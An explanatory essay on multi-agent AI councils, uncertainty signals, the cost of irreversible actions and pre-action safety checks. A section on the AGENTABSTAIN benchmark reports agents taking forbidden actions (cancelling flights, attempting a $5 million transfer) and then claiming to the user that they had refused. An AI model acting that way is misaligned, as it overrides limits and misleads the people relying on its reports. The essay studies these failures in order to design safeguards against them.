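When two agents program together instead of one, neither sees everything and they have to talk to each other. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *The Collaboration Gap* using six-by-six mazes. They made two copies of each maze and hid about half the squares in each, so that the copies together showed the whole maze. A single agent solved the maze once from a full map and once from the two half-maps. Then two copies of the same model each received one half-map and had to agree on every move.

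The score measures how far an attempt got toward the goal. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the last valid position is *b* steps from the goal, the score is (*a* − *b*) / *a*. An attempt at an eight-step maze that stops two steps short scores 0.75.

About a third of the 32 models did significantly worse when a single agent had to combine two half-maps. Nearly all did worse when two agents had to talk, although together the agents had the same information. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups failed because members kept facts to themselves. The maze agents usually described their maps but often misunderstood each other. In one run, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. Neither noticed the mismatch, because the start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where both readings are the same.

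The first message greatly affected the score. OpenAI's o3 opened by listing every square it could see and explaining how it numbered them, while the weaker GPT-4.1 mini just suggested a direction and asked what its partner saw. When the two models worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 began and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39, but they did much better when o3 wrote the opening message and then left. That message gave them a common way to describe positions. It couldn't have given them the route, because o3 had seen only half the maze. A developer could include the same way of describing positions in every agent's instructions.

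### When extra agents pay for themselves

Open-ended research divides more easily than code. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent has several sub-agents search at the same time. One test question asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent looked them up one after another and failed, while the group divided the companies among its sub-agents and succeeded. On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2 per cent better than Claude Opus 4 alone.

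That comparison didn't give the single agent and the multi-agent system the same token budget. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times the single agent's use. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2 per cent gain may therefore come from the larger budget, as it did for councils that answer questions.

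But a single agent may not use four times the tokens as well as several agents would. The lead agent's context holds 200,000 tokens, and a long search can fill it. Having sub-agents search in their own context windows leaves more room in the lead agent's, though their short reports can lose details. Running sub-agents in parallel, and letting each use several tools at once, also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent. A company that needs an answer quickly may find this worth the money, even if a single agent could have found the same answer more slowly.

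The gains depended on how well the lead agent divided the work. When it gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others ran the same search on current supply chains. Early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Anthropic now tells the lead agent to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Anthropic considers most programming a poor fit for several agents because fewer parts of the work can run in parallel, which agrees with the results for paired programmers.

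Anthropic gave the lead role to its stronger model, but a small test by Kim and colleagues suggests the opposite arrangement may work better. They combined a strong and a weak model from each of three companies and tested them on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three companies, the group scored higher when the strong model searched and the weak one coordinated. The differences were only two to five points, too small to show which arrangement is better.

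### What changes with better models

On a fixed set of tasks, working in a group helps better models less. GPT-5 nano solved 5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems alone and 35 per cent in its best group, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75 per cent alone and at most 70 per cent in a group. Anthropic, however, believes that groups become more valuable once models are capable enough. Both can be true if people give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent again runs out of room or time.

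Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, comparing each model's score as a single agent with its score in its best group. GPT-5.2 rose from 45 to 48 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro from 36 to 50, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 48. Groups still helped most where the single agent was weakest. Separate agents had done badly on this benchmark with the older models, but they beat a single agent by four points with Gemini 3 Pro and two with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.2, they scored ten points lower than a single agent.

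The regression was less reliable on the three newer models. It had picked the best design 87 per cent of the time on held-out configurations of the original models, but it predicted that the hybrid would win on all three newer ones, and a coordinator or a debate did better on each. A developer who changes models should therefore repeat the comparison with a single agent.

Better models might also work together better, so dividing a job would hurt their performance less. In the mazes, stronger models' performance generally dropped less when they had to communicate. But when pairs of agents shared programming work, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more performance than the weaker Qwen models did, although the Qwen models also scored lower when working alone. All these results come from models released by the end of 2025.

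## Can a system tell when it is uncertain enough to call a council?

Discussion tends to help groups that are often wrong and harm groups that are usually right, so a developer may want a council only for doubtful cases. One agent answers first, and a program reads a signal of how likely that answer is to be right. The program calls the council if the signal falls below a threshold and otherwise keeps the first answer.

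Let one answer cost 1, let a council cost K more, and let u be the share of questions that go to the council. The average cost per question is then

1 + uK

Suppose a single agent's answer takes 1 unit of compute and calling a council takes 10 more. If the program calls the council for 20 per cent of questions, the average is 1 + 0.2 · 10 = 3 units per question, compared with 11 if it calls the council for every question. A fair comparison is a vote among three single-agent answers to every question, which also takes 3 units.

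Choosing which questions to discuss can also improve accuracy. In the earlier example, a round of discussion raised accuracy from 60 to 66 per cent in one group and lowered it from 90 to 84 per cent in another. Suppose a group at 90 per cent has a signal that picks out a fifth of the questions, and the group is right on 60 per cent of those and 97.5 per cent of the rest. Discussing only that fifth would raise accuracy on it by six points, bringing overall accuracy to 91.2 per cent. Discussing a random fifth would lower overall accuracy to 88.8 per cent.

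### Asking the model how sure it is

The signals that need the least extra computation come with the first answer. A model can state its confidence as a number, or a program can read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. In *Debate Only When Necessary*, Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025) average these probabilities over the whole answer, and use stated confidence when the probabilities aren't available. If the score is too low, two more agents answer. All three then read one another's answers and confidence scores and revise once.

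A full debate of this kind takes six calls. On MUSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, selective debate used 1.4 calls on average across five models. It was more accurate than full debate for four of the models and 0.2 points less accurate for the fifth.

Selective debate clearly saves calls, but debate can't explain all of the accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.02 calls, so it debated about three of the 756 questions. Yet it scored 1.5 points above the single-agent baseline, a difference of 11 questions. Its first answers must already have been better than the baseline's, perhaps because of a different prompt. On another test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.7 per cent whether it never debated or always did, and 71.2 per cent with selective debate, a difference of one question out of 229.

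Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, found a clearer difference between selective and full debate. Their system decided whether one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it or has no relation to it. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of a system's findings that are right with the share of real cases it finds, averaged over the three labels. The score was 0.562 without debate, 0.561 with debate on every pair of statements, and 0.585 with debate on the least certain 14 per cent, those below a confidence threshold of 0.70. They picked that threshold after comparing several on the same pairs, which probably inflates the result. The result also depends on the exact threshold, since raising it to 0.75 increased the share of debated pairs to 48 per cent and lowered the score to 0.571.

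### Disagreement between samples and between models

A program can sample several answers and call a council if they disagree, instead of relying on one confidence score. The extra samples use up much of the saving. With the costs above, taking ten samples for every question and calling a council for 20 per cent of questions would cost 12, more than calling a council for every question.

Agreement can also be misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 per cent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in fewer cases, 62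 per cent, but its majority answer was wrong in a smaller share of them, 36 per cent.

Ding also compared sample agreement with stated confidence on 50 GPQA questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, but the margins of error were too wide to show which one predicts correctness better.

A second model can expose mistakes that the first makes consistently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared the meaning of answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When one model's sampled answers agreed, the models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones. Using both measures was a better guide to when a system should withhold an answer than using sample agreement alone.

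*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method in which the second model reads the first model's answer without writing its own, while a program measures how improbable the answer's words are under the second model. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two different models instead go straight into a debate, which ends when they agree or if they merely swap answers from round to round. Adding more debaters required much more computation and left accuracy about the same.

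### A classifier that reads signs of hesitation

An answer's wording may show doubt that the confidence score misses. In *iMAD* (2026), Fan, Yoon and Ji have one agent answer a question, argue for a plausible alternative, and state its confidence in both. A program extracts 41 features from the text, including readability, counts of nouns and verbs, the type of question, and hedging words. A small neural network combines these features with the confidence score to produce a number between 0 and 1, and the system starts a debate if that number is below 0.7.

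Fan and colleagues trained this classifier on two datasets and tested it on six others. They object that *Debate Only When Necessary* needs questions with known answers from the same test to set its threshold, and a developer may not have them. The table gives their results with Gemini 2.0 Flash on medical exam questions (MedQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Method | MedQA accuracy | MedQA tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
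|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6% | 653 | 71.3% | 618 |
| Vote among five answers | 77.3% | 3,482 | 74.5% | 3,622 |
| Debate on every question | 81.9% | 4,034 | 76.4% | 3,446 |
| *Debate Only When Necessary* | 79.2% | 1,161 | 72.6% | 812 |
| iMAD | 82.0% | 1,300 | 84.8% | 1,025 |

Fan and colleagues report token savings of up to 92 per cent and accuracy gains of up to 13.5 points, but these come from different comparisons. The saving is measured against a larger debate system that used 16,832 tokens per MedQA question, and the gain against a single answer on GSM8K. That single-answer score looks low compared with the 88.4 per cent that Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured for the same model on reworded GSM8K problems in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. Fan and colleagues limited outputs to 512 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short.

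The MedQA result is more informative because the researchers also recorded how debate would have changed each answer. Debating every question corrected 11.9 per cent of the answers and turned 6.6 per cent from right to wrong, a net gain of 5.3 points. iMAD debated only 13.5 per cent of the questions, which corrected 7.1 per cent of all answers and made 1.7 per cent wrong. Its net gain of 5.4 points was about the same as that of full debate, using a third of the tokens. A perfect classifier, which would choose debate only when it corrected the answer, would have gained 11.9 points.

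### A doubtful answer that the council can correct

A council may be unable to correct an answer even when the doubt is justified. Yoa and colleagues explicitly include the ability to correct answers as a condition in the theory behind their method, LASE. A leader answers first, and a program checks the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. If the model gave one of them a low probability, or spread its probability over many alternatives, another agent challenges the solution and the leader revises it. If the doubt remains, a helper and then an expert give hints. The process stops as soon as the leader's answer passes the check.

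Let u be the share of questions that trigger this process. Let ρ be the chance that at least one consulted agent has what the paper calls a correct seed, a response that fits the truth better than any alternative. In plain terms, some member must already hold the right answer. If reading it raises the leader's chance of being right by at least δ, and the other consultations do no harm on average, then accuracy rises by at least

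u · ρ · δ

With u = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the guaranteed gain is four percentage points. If no consulted agent ever has the right answer, ρ is zero and so is the guaranteed gain.

Yoa and colleagues assume this condition holds without measuring ρ or δ. They even prompt the helpers not to give a final answer. They argue that a good objection can have the same effect as a right answer, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

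On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, LASE raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 80.0 to 87.2 per cent and increased its tokens per problem from about 700 to 1,100. A vote among seven answers reached 86.4 per cent with 5,200 tokens. A vote among five LASE answers used about as many tokens and reached 88.0 per cent, which is eight more problems out of 500. With GPT-4.1 mini, LASE gained only 1.2 points over a single answer. Stricter thresholds raised that model's trigger rate from about 21 to 43 per cent but changed its accuracy by no more than a point.

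### Confidence in work that takes many steps

An agent with tools has to judge whether a whole series of actions will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. A reviewer running on the same model as the agent then estimated the chance that each repair was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
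|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A trigger can still work when an agent is overconfident, because a developer can raise the threshold, but only if successful repairs get higher estimates than failed ones. AUROC, a common measure of this, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The reviewers' estimates scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work began scored 0.53 to 0.64, though the difference could be due to chance. Estimates made during the work fell as it progressed, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

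Calling a council whenever the reviewer's estimate was below 70 per cent would have missed 72 per cent of the failed repairs. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced that share to 45 per cent but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Training can improve the signal. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to state at every step how likely it was to complete the task. The reward for a stated confidence c was

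1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the agent later succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. An agent with a 30 per cent chance earns 0.79 on average by saying 0.3, but only 0.43 by saying 0.9.

Training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 on recorded runs in three simulated environments. Much of this gain may reflect how far a run had got, since a formula that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and output length, the trained confidence still scored 0.63–0.81, so the agent had learned more than those two signals.

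In live household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could often recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A developer could use the agent's stated confidence to send hard tasks to a council at the start, but it is less suited to detecting an attempt that goes wrong halfway.

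### Doubt about reasoning, facts and goals

A confidence score doesn't show why an agent is unsure. Suppose the agent in the customer-table case has all the logs but struggles to work out whether any program still depends on the table. More reasoning may settle this. A council can help if its members check one another's steps, though a single agent given more time to reason may do as well.

If the agent doesn't know whether the data owner has approved the deletion, it needs a fact, and a council helps only if a member has that fact or notices that it is missing. Otherwise the agent should check the approvals file or write to the owner.

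Kaddour and colleagues give an example of such a gap. Before a repair to a web browser, an agent put the chance of success at 45 per cent because it didn't know the exact name of a setting and had no documentation to look it up in. It needed that documentation more than a second opinion. After the repair, a reviewer saw plausible code and raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the repair failed.

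The company may also not have decided whether cheaper storage is worth losing old records. More facts about costs and uses may narrow any disagreement, but they can't determine how much the company should care about saving money or keeping records. A council can set out the consequences and point out that the choice depends on the company's goals, but its majority has no authority to choose those goals. Copies of one model may also agree simply because they share a preference. The agent should ask whoever is responsible for the decision.

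A system can record some of these differences in its votes. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes CAMP, in which a chair acting as an attending physician reads a hospital note and judges a list of possible diagnoses. The chair then chooses three specialist roles to suit the case. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse each diagnosis, or stays neutral if the evidence is insufficient or the diagnosis is outside its field. It gives reasons for each vote and quotes the note.

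If the specialists who take a side agree and outnumber the neutral ones, their verdict stands. If they agree but don't outnumber them, the chair's first judgement stands, because the panel lacks the expertise. The chair weighs the arguments only when some specialists say "keep" and others say "refuse". In one case, two specialists rejected a diagnosis of breast infection because there was no fever or abscess, while a third pointed to local redness and swelling. The chair correctly accepted the diagnosis, reasoning that fever and an abscess would appear only at a later stage.

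On 2,000 notes with Llama 3.1 70B, CAMP reached an F1 of 87.50 out of 100 using about 15,500 tokens per note, while a majority vote reached 85.84 using 6,300. CAMP used about two and a half times the tokens to gain 1.7 points, and it got every diagnosis right in only slightly more notes, 67.10 per cent against 66.55. Token savings are limited because all three specialists read every note and only the final weighing of arguments is selective. CAMP's lead over the next-best method was larger with GPT-OSS-20B, at 5.7 points, but two other multi-agent methods scored slightly higher than CAMP with Gemma 3 27B.

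Neutral votes show that a panel can't judge a diagnosis, but they don't supply the missing evidence. Lu and colleagues then let the chair decide, because their system has to answer from the note alone. If an agent can order a test or ask a person, it would be better to do that.

### Errors that never reach the council

A system that calls a council only when it is uncertain will miss the errors it makes with confidence. On MedQA, a single agent answered 23.4 per cent of the questions incorrectly, and iMAD's classifier sent only about a third of these errors to debate. Debate wouldn't have corrected most of the errors that the classifier missed, but it would have corrected the rest, which made up 4.8 per cent of all questions.

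LASE has the same weakness. Even when the model gave every token of its final answer a probability of at least 0.99, the answer was wrong 14.5 per cent of the time. Yoa and colleagues accept these errors for the sake of efficiency. They say forcing a debate in these cases often achieves little, because a confident leader resists criticism and helpers that run on the same model tend to confirm its mistake.

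Helpers from other companies are a better check, but their errors overlap too. Ding also found this overlap between GPT models and two of three Claude models. In the software experiment, before work began, the three models predicted whether a repair would succeed. They agreed on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs in the finished repair instead, they agreed on only 44 per cent of the tasks, but 38 per cent of the shared predictions were right. Agreement was therefore somewhat more informative when the models looked for bugs, though still usually wrong.

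In the customer-table case, the first agent may be certain that no program uses the table, and it may be right. But if it never considers the approval, its confidence is no guide to whether the deletion is allowed. A fixed rule avoids this problem by making the software check the approvals file before any deletion of customer data, however confident the agent is. The check needs no council, and it makes most sense for actions where a single mistake would do serious damage.

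## How much should it matter that an action cannot be undone?

A company would be unlikely to call a council to decide whether an agent may read a file, because a mistake there would do almost no harm. It might well call one before an agent deletes the only copy of a customer table, even if the agent is probably right. A signal of doubt measures only the chance of a mistake, so the company also has to estimate how much harm a mistake would do.

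### A rule for calling a council

Suppose the first agent has a plan and will carry it out unless a council blocks it. Whether the council is worth calling depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the planned action is wrong
- d, the chance that the council catches a wrong action
- L, the loss from a wrong action
- f, the chance that the council blocks a right action
- M, the loss from blocking a right action
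- c, the cost of calling the council

If the plan is wrong, the council saves the company L with probability d, which is worth pdL on average. If the plan is right, the council blocks it with probability f and costs the company M, or (1 − p)fM on average. The company pays c either way. Calling the council therefore pays if

p · d · L − (1 − p) · f · M > c

The figures here for the customer table are invented. Two per cent of such deletions are wrong, and each wrong one costs $50,000. The council catches half of the wrong deletions but also blocks 5 per cent of the right ones. Each right deletion saves $200 in storage, which the company loses if the council blocks it. The council costs $5.

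| Case | Losses prevented | Losses from wrong blocks | Cost of council | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | $500 | $9.80 | $5 | $485.20 |
| Backup, so L = $100 | $1 | $9.80 | $5 | −$13.80 |
| Shared error, so d = 0.01 | $10 | $9.80 | $5 | −$4.80 |

Without a backup, the council is worth about $485 per deletion. If the company can restore the table from a backup for $100, the same council loses money, although the agent is just as likely to be wrong. With these figures, the council breaks even when a mistake costs $1,480. Irreversibility enters the rule only through L, so it makes catching a mistake more valuable without making the council better at catching one.

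In the last row, the deletion is as irreversible as in the first, but the council members nearly always share the first agent's error. This can happen if they run on the same model or all get a brief that leaves out the approval rule. d measures the council's success only in cases where the first agent is wrong. A council that judges 98 per cent of all deletions correctly may still have a d of zero, because the other 2 per cent may include every deletion the first agent gets wrong.

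A company will rarely know p precisely, and an agent's own estimate of it can be far too low, as Kaddour and colleagues found for software repairs. When L is large, a rough estimate of p may be enough. With the other figures unchanged, the council is worth $35 per deletion if p is 0.2 per cent and $2,486 if p is 10 per cent. The rule also uses averages, which understate a loss that the company might not survive, so the company should set L for such a loss above the amount of money at stake.

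### Which actions an agent can take back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them.

| Class | Meaning | Examples | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, querying a database | None |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag | Usually small |
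| Compensable | No exact undo exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email and then a correction, cancelling a ticket for a fee | Always above zero |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or only at a prohibitive cost | A settled payment, deleting unique data without a backup | The loss is permanent |

Zhai and colleagues use the first label, idempotent, only for actions that leave the world unchanged. Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, a definition that also covers deleting a table.

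A command's class depends on the data it acts on. Deleting a file is reversible if the agent can create the same file again, but irreversible if the file was the only copy. Software that sorts actions by risk therefore has to check the state of the data as well as the command. For the customer table, it would have to check that a backup exists and that the company can restore it.

Zhai and colleagues developed the classes for users who change their minds while an agent is working, but the classes apply equally to mistakes. An agent can always drop a bad idea from its context, but the effects of acting on it may remain. Better planning doesn't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. Developers can make it easier by changing the tools, for example by adding an undo function or moving irreversible steps to the end of a job.

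The researchers also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. This ratio can't stand in for L because it doesn't account for how much damage each tool can do. An agent with 19 tools for reading data and one for deleting it has a ratio of 0.95, however much data that one tool can delete. The ratio also doesn't measure how often or how early an agent uses each tool, so an agent with a high ratio may still delete data on its first step.

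### A verdict that cannot change the decision

The $485 compares the council with an agent that deletes the table at once. The company has a better alternative, which is to leave the table where it is. Deleting at once saves $200 in 98 per cent of cases and loses $50,000 in the other 2 per cent, for an average of

0.98 · 200 − 0.02 · 50,000 = −$804

The council improves this by $485, to about −$319. Leaving the table alone gains and loses nothing, so it beats both.

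The council's approval is not enough to justify a deletion. Out of 10,000 planned deletions, 200 are wrong, and the council approves 100 of them. It also approves 9,310 of the 9,800 right ones, so about 1.1 per cent of approved deletions are wrong. The average loss per approved deletion is $531, while the average saving is $198. The council would have to catch about 82 per cent of the wrong plans for its approval to justify deletion and cover its own cost.

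Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is a classic source for the idea behind this comparison, the value of information. This is the most a decision-maker should pay to have the information before choosing, and it comes from comparing the best choice with the information to the best choice without it. Information that can't change the choice has no value, however accurate it is. The $5 council has no value in this sense for a company that would otherwise keep the table, because the company should keep it whatever the council concludes. Even a perfect adviser would be worth at most $196 to that company, the average saving from carrying out only the right deletions.

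A council can look valuable because the system around it takes too much risk. A developer should first ask what the agent should do without further advice, and then whether a council's verdict could change that.

### What waiting is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developments that permanently damage a natural environment whose future value is unknown. A government that preserves a valley can still build a dam there if it learns that the dam is worth more, but once it has built the dam, it can't restore the valley if it learns that the valley was worth more. Preservation keeps the choice open, so it is worth more than its expected benefits alone.

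This extra worth is called quasi-option value. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty and the decision-maker can learn something during the delay.

The customer table can show why. Suppose that only one deletion in 500 is wrong, so that deleting at once is a reasonable gamble:

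0.998 · 200 − 0.002 · 50,000 = $99.60

Waiting a day costs $5, but by then the data owner will have said whether the company still needs the table. The agent can delete it in the 99.8 per cent of cases where that is right and keep it in the rest:

0.998 · 200 − 5 = $194.60

Waiting is better by $95. But if the owner is on holiday and nobody else will learn anything by tomorrow, the agent will face the same gamble then and will have lost $5 by waiting.

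The term "option value" can mean two different quantities here, and Traeger (2014) works out how they are related in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has decided to wait, which is $100 in the example. The option value in investment theory is the net gain from waiting instead of acting, which is $95 after subtracting the cost of the delay.

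A council also delays the action, but the delay may have no option value if the members only discuss the same brief, because no new evidence arrives. The members may still work out something the first agent missed, though a single agent with more time to think might too.

A delay is more useful if someone uses it to collect evidence. The agent could write to the owner before calling the council, so that the answer may arrive during the discussion. It could also rename the table for a month, if company rules allow it. Any program that still depends on the table would then fail before the data is gone, and the agent could restore the old name within seconds.

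### Do agents stop when they should?

Leaving the table alone is a good policy only if the agent follows it. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents hold back when they have a reason to. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair has one task that the agent should complete and a nearly identical one that it should not. The two differ in one detail of the instructions, data or tools, such as a missing parameter or contradictory records. To pass the second task, the agent has to withhold the action and either refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right.

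The researchers tested 17 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4 per cent. On average, the models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks that called for action but 59.1 per cent of those that called for restraint. They did worst when evidence conflicted, getting an average of 28 per cent of pairs right, and best when they lacked a necessary tool, at 67 per cent, perhaps because a missing tool is hard to overlook.

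Agents correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved changing the environment and in 61.8 per cent of tasks that only asked for information. These results don't suggest that the models treated a lasting change as a reason for extra caution.

Some agents found the problem only after they had acted. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6 per cent of the runs that called for restraint, the agent carried out the action and then told the user it had refused. Among those runs, GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of the ones where the task involved a change. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

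Liu and colleagues found that in 74 per cent of failures where the warning appeared during the work, a tool had returned the decisive information and the agent went ahead anyway. A second reader who could see the same record would have had a chance to catch the mistake, but a council given only a short brief might not have.

The failure rate can't be used as p, because Liu and colleagues designed half of the tasks to call for restraint. In a real job, far fewer actions will have a hidden reason to stop. If one deletion in 20 has such a reason, and the agent misses it 41 per cent of the time, about 2 per cent of all its deletions are wrong, which is the figure in the customer-table example. Language models generated the tasks, although three human reviewers each rated at least 94 of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed. Each model attempted each task once, and none of the models dated from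 after May 2026.

### Checks between the plan and the action

If agents often fail to stop themselves, other software can stop them. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a program that uses fixed rules to allow or refuse each action before it takes effect. The program will refuse some valid actions, but the agent can correct its request and try again. In the rule, this means M is small and L is large, so a fairly high f is acceptable. The argument is weaker when a refusal also does serious harm, such as just before a deadline. It also assumes that the agent's mistakes are honest, because guarding against an agent that tries to deceive the check requires other safeguards.

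Before an action that changes data, the software in *POLAR* (2026) searches for a complete sequence of actions that would undo it. In the version with published comparisons, it refuses the action if it finds no such sequence or if the sequence scores too low. The researchers tested it on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's rules. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the average task reward rose from 0.351 without the check to 0.462 with it. A simpler method reached 0.440, and the difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. The reward counts completed tasks, so the gain already accounts for correct actions that the software refused. When an action is both necessary and irreversible, however, refusing it only postpones the decision until somebody with more information can make it.

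*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent pause rather than simply refuse, and that what it does next depend on what is missing. If a required detail is absent, the agent asks for it. If it can't confirm the state of the data, it runs one limited check and passes the case on if the check fails. If nobody has authorised the step, it explains the consequences and asks for explicit approval.

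In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, this kind of enforcement blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions and left 75 to 92 per cent of authorised scenarios usable. That roughly corresponds to a d of about 0.9 and an f between 0.08 and 0.25. With the customer-table figures, even the worst combination of these rates would be worth $826 per deletion before the cost of the check, slightly more than leaving the table alone. But rates from constructed scenarios may not carry over to a company's real work, where mistakes can be less obvious.

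*Think Before You Act* (2026) adds a separate model to the fixed rules. Code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts, while the separate model answers prepared yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. A flagged action goes back to the agent with an explanation. The researchers compared agents with and without these checks on τ²-bench, measuring how often an agent solved a task in all three attempts.

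On technical support tasks for a telephone company, this share rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight agents. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 39.5 to 80.7 per cent, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 from 74.6 to 82.5. But the main failure in those tasks is giving up too early, which one of the checks targets, so the gain is weak evidence about whether the checks prevent harmful actions. The airline tasks depend more on which booking changes are permitted. Four of six agents improved on them and two got worse, but there were only 50 tasks. The agents with checks also had extra chances to revise their work, which may explain part of any gain.

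The same experiment shows how a check can do harm. In an offline test on the airline tasks, the check against giving up flagged 26 per cent of the cases in which an agent had stopped or called in a person during an otherwise successful run. The researchers switched it off for those tasks. Also, after a check rejects two versions of a change, their software carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but a system that can delete unique data should leave the data alone after two rejections.

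### What else the company could do

There are usually other safeguards besides a council. The table compares several options with deleting the customer table at once, using p = 0.02, L = $50,000 and M = $200 as before. The other figures are also invented, based on the assumption that most wrong deletions lack an approval and that checking the file would reveal this.

| Option | d | f | Cost | Net benefit |
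|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separate check by another model | 0.40 | 0.05 | $1 | $389 |
| Council | 0.50 | 0.05 | $5 | $485 |
| Leave the table alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | $0 | $804 |
| Look in the approvals file | 0.90 | 0 | $1 | $899 |
| Ask the data owner | 0.98 | 0 | $25 | $955 |
| Make a backup first | – | – | $10 | $988 |

The backup lowers the loss from each mistake to $100, but it doesn't catch any mistakes. It helps only when the company can reverse the loss by restoring data, so it wouldn't help if an agent sent customer records to an outside firm. With a backup, the agent still needs the owner's approval, even if a calculation favours going ahead without it.

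Asking the owner settles directly whether the agent has permission, but it takes up the owner's time. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft research prototype that asks the user to approve high-stakes actions. The designers wanted the agents to interrupt the user as little as possible. They had no reliable signal of when to interrupt, and they set the threshold for asking for help by trial and error. For the customer table, the company's rule already sets when to ask, so the agent doesn't need to judge this itself.

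The value of a person's approval also depends on what they are asked. *POLAR* includes an untested option that looks for a word of consent in the user's recent messages and, if it finds none, asks for a yes or no. A user who says yes may not know that the deletion also needs the owner's approval. Mozannar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people and AI together did worse than either alone, because the people trusted the AI too much or too little. A useful request would include the table's name, the lack of a backup and the fact that the owner has not approved the deletion.

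The case for a council is strongest when the decisive question needs judgement and can't be settled quickly by checking a file or asking someone, for example when the logs are complete but confusing. If the loss is $50,000 and p is 0.02, each percentage point added to d is worth $10. A council that catches ten percentage points more of the wrong deletions than a single check is then worth $100 more, for an extra cost of $4. As the loss grows, a smaller improvement is enough to cover the cost of the extra members. But a second check by a model from another company might bring the same improvement for less.

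The closest thing to an experiment on this question comes from materials science. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes a system in which two GPT-5 critics review an agent's full record before the agent submits a simulation job. Each critic votes to pass the job, raise a concern, reject it or mark it as malicious, and a single rejection sends the job back for revision. The critics vote independently, so they are not a council. A faulty job wastes computing time, but the agent can run a corrected one.

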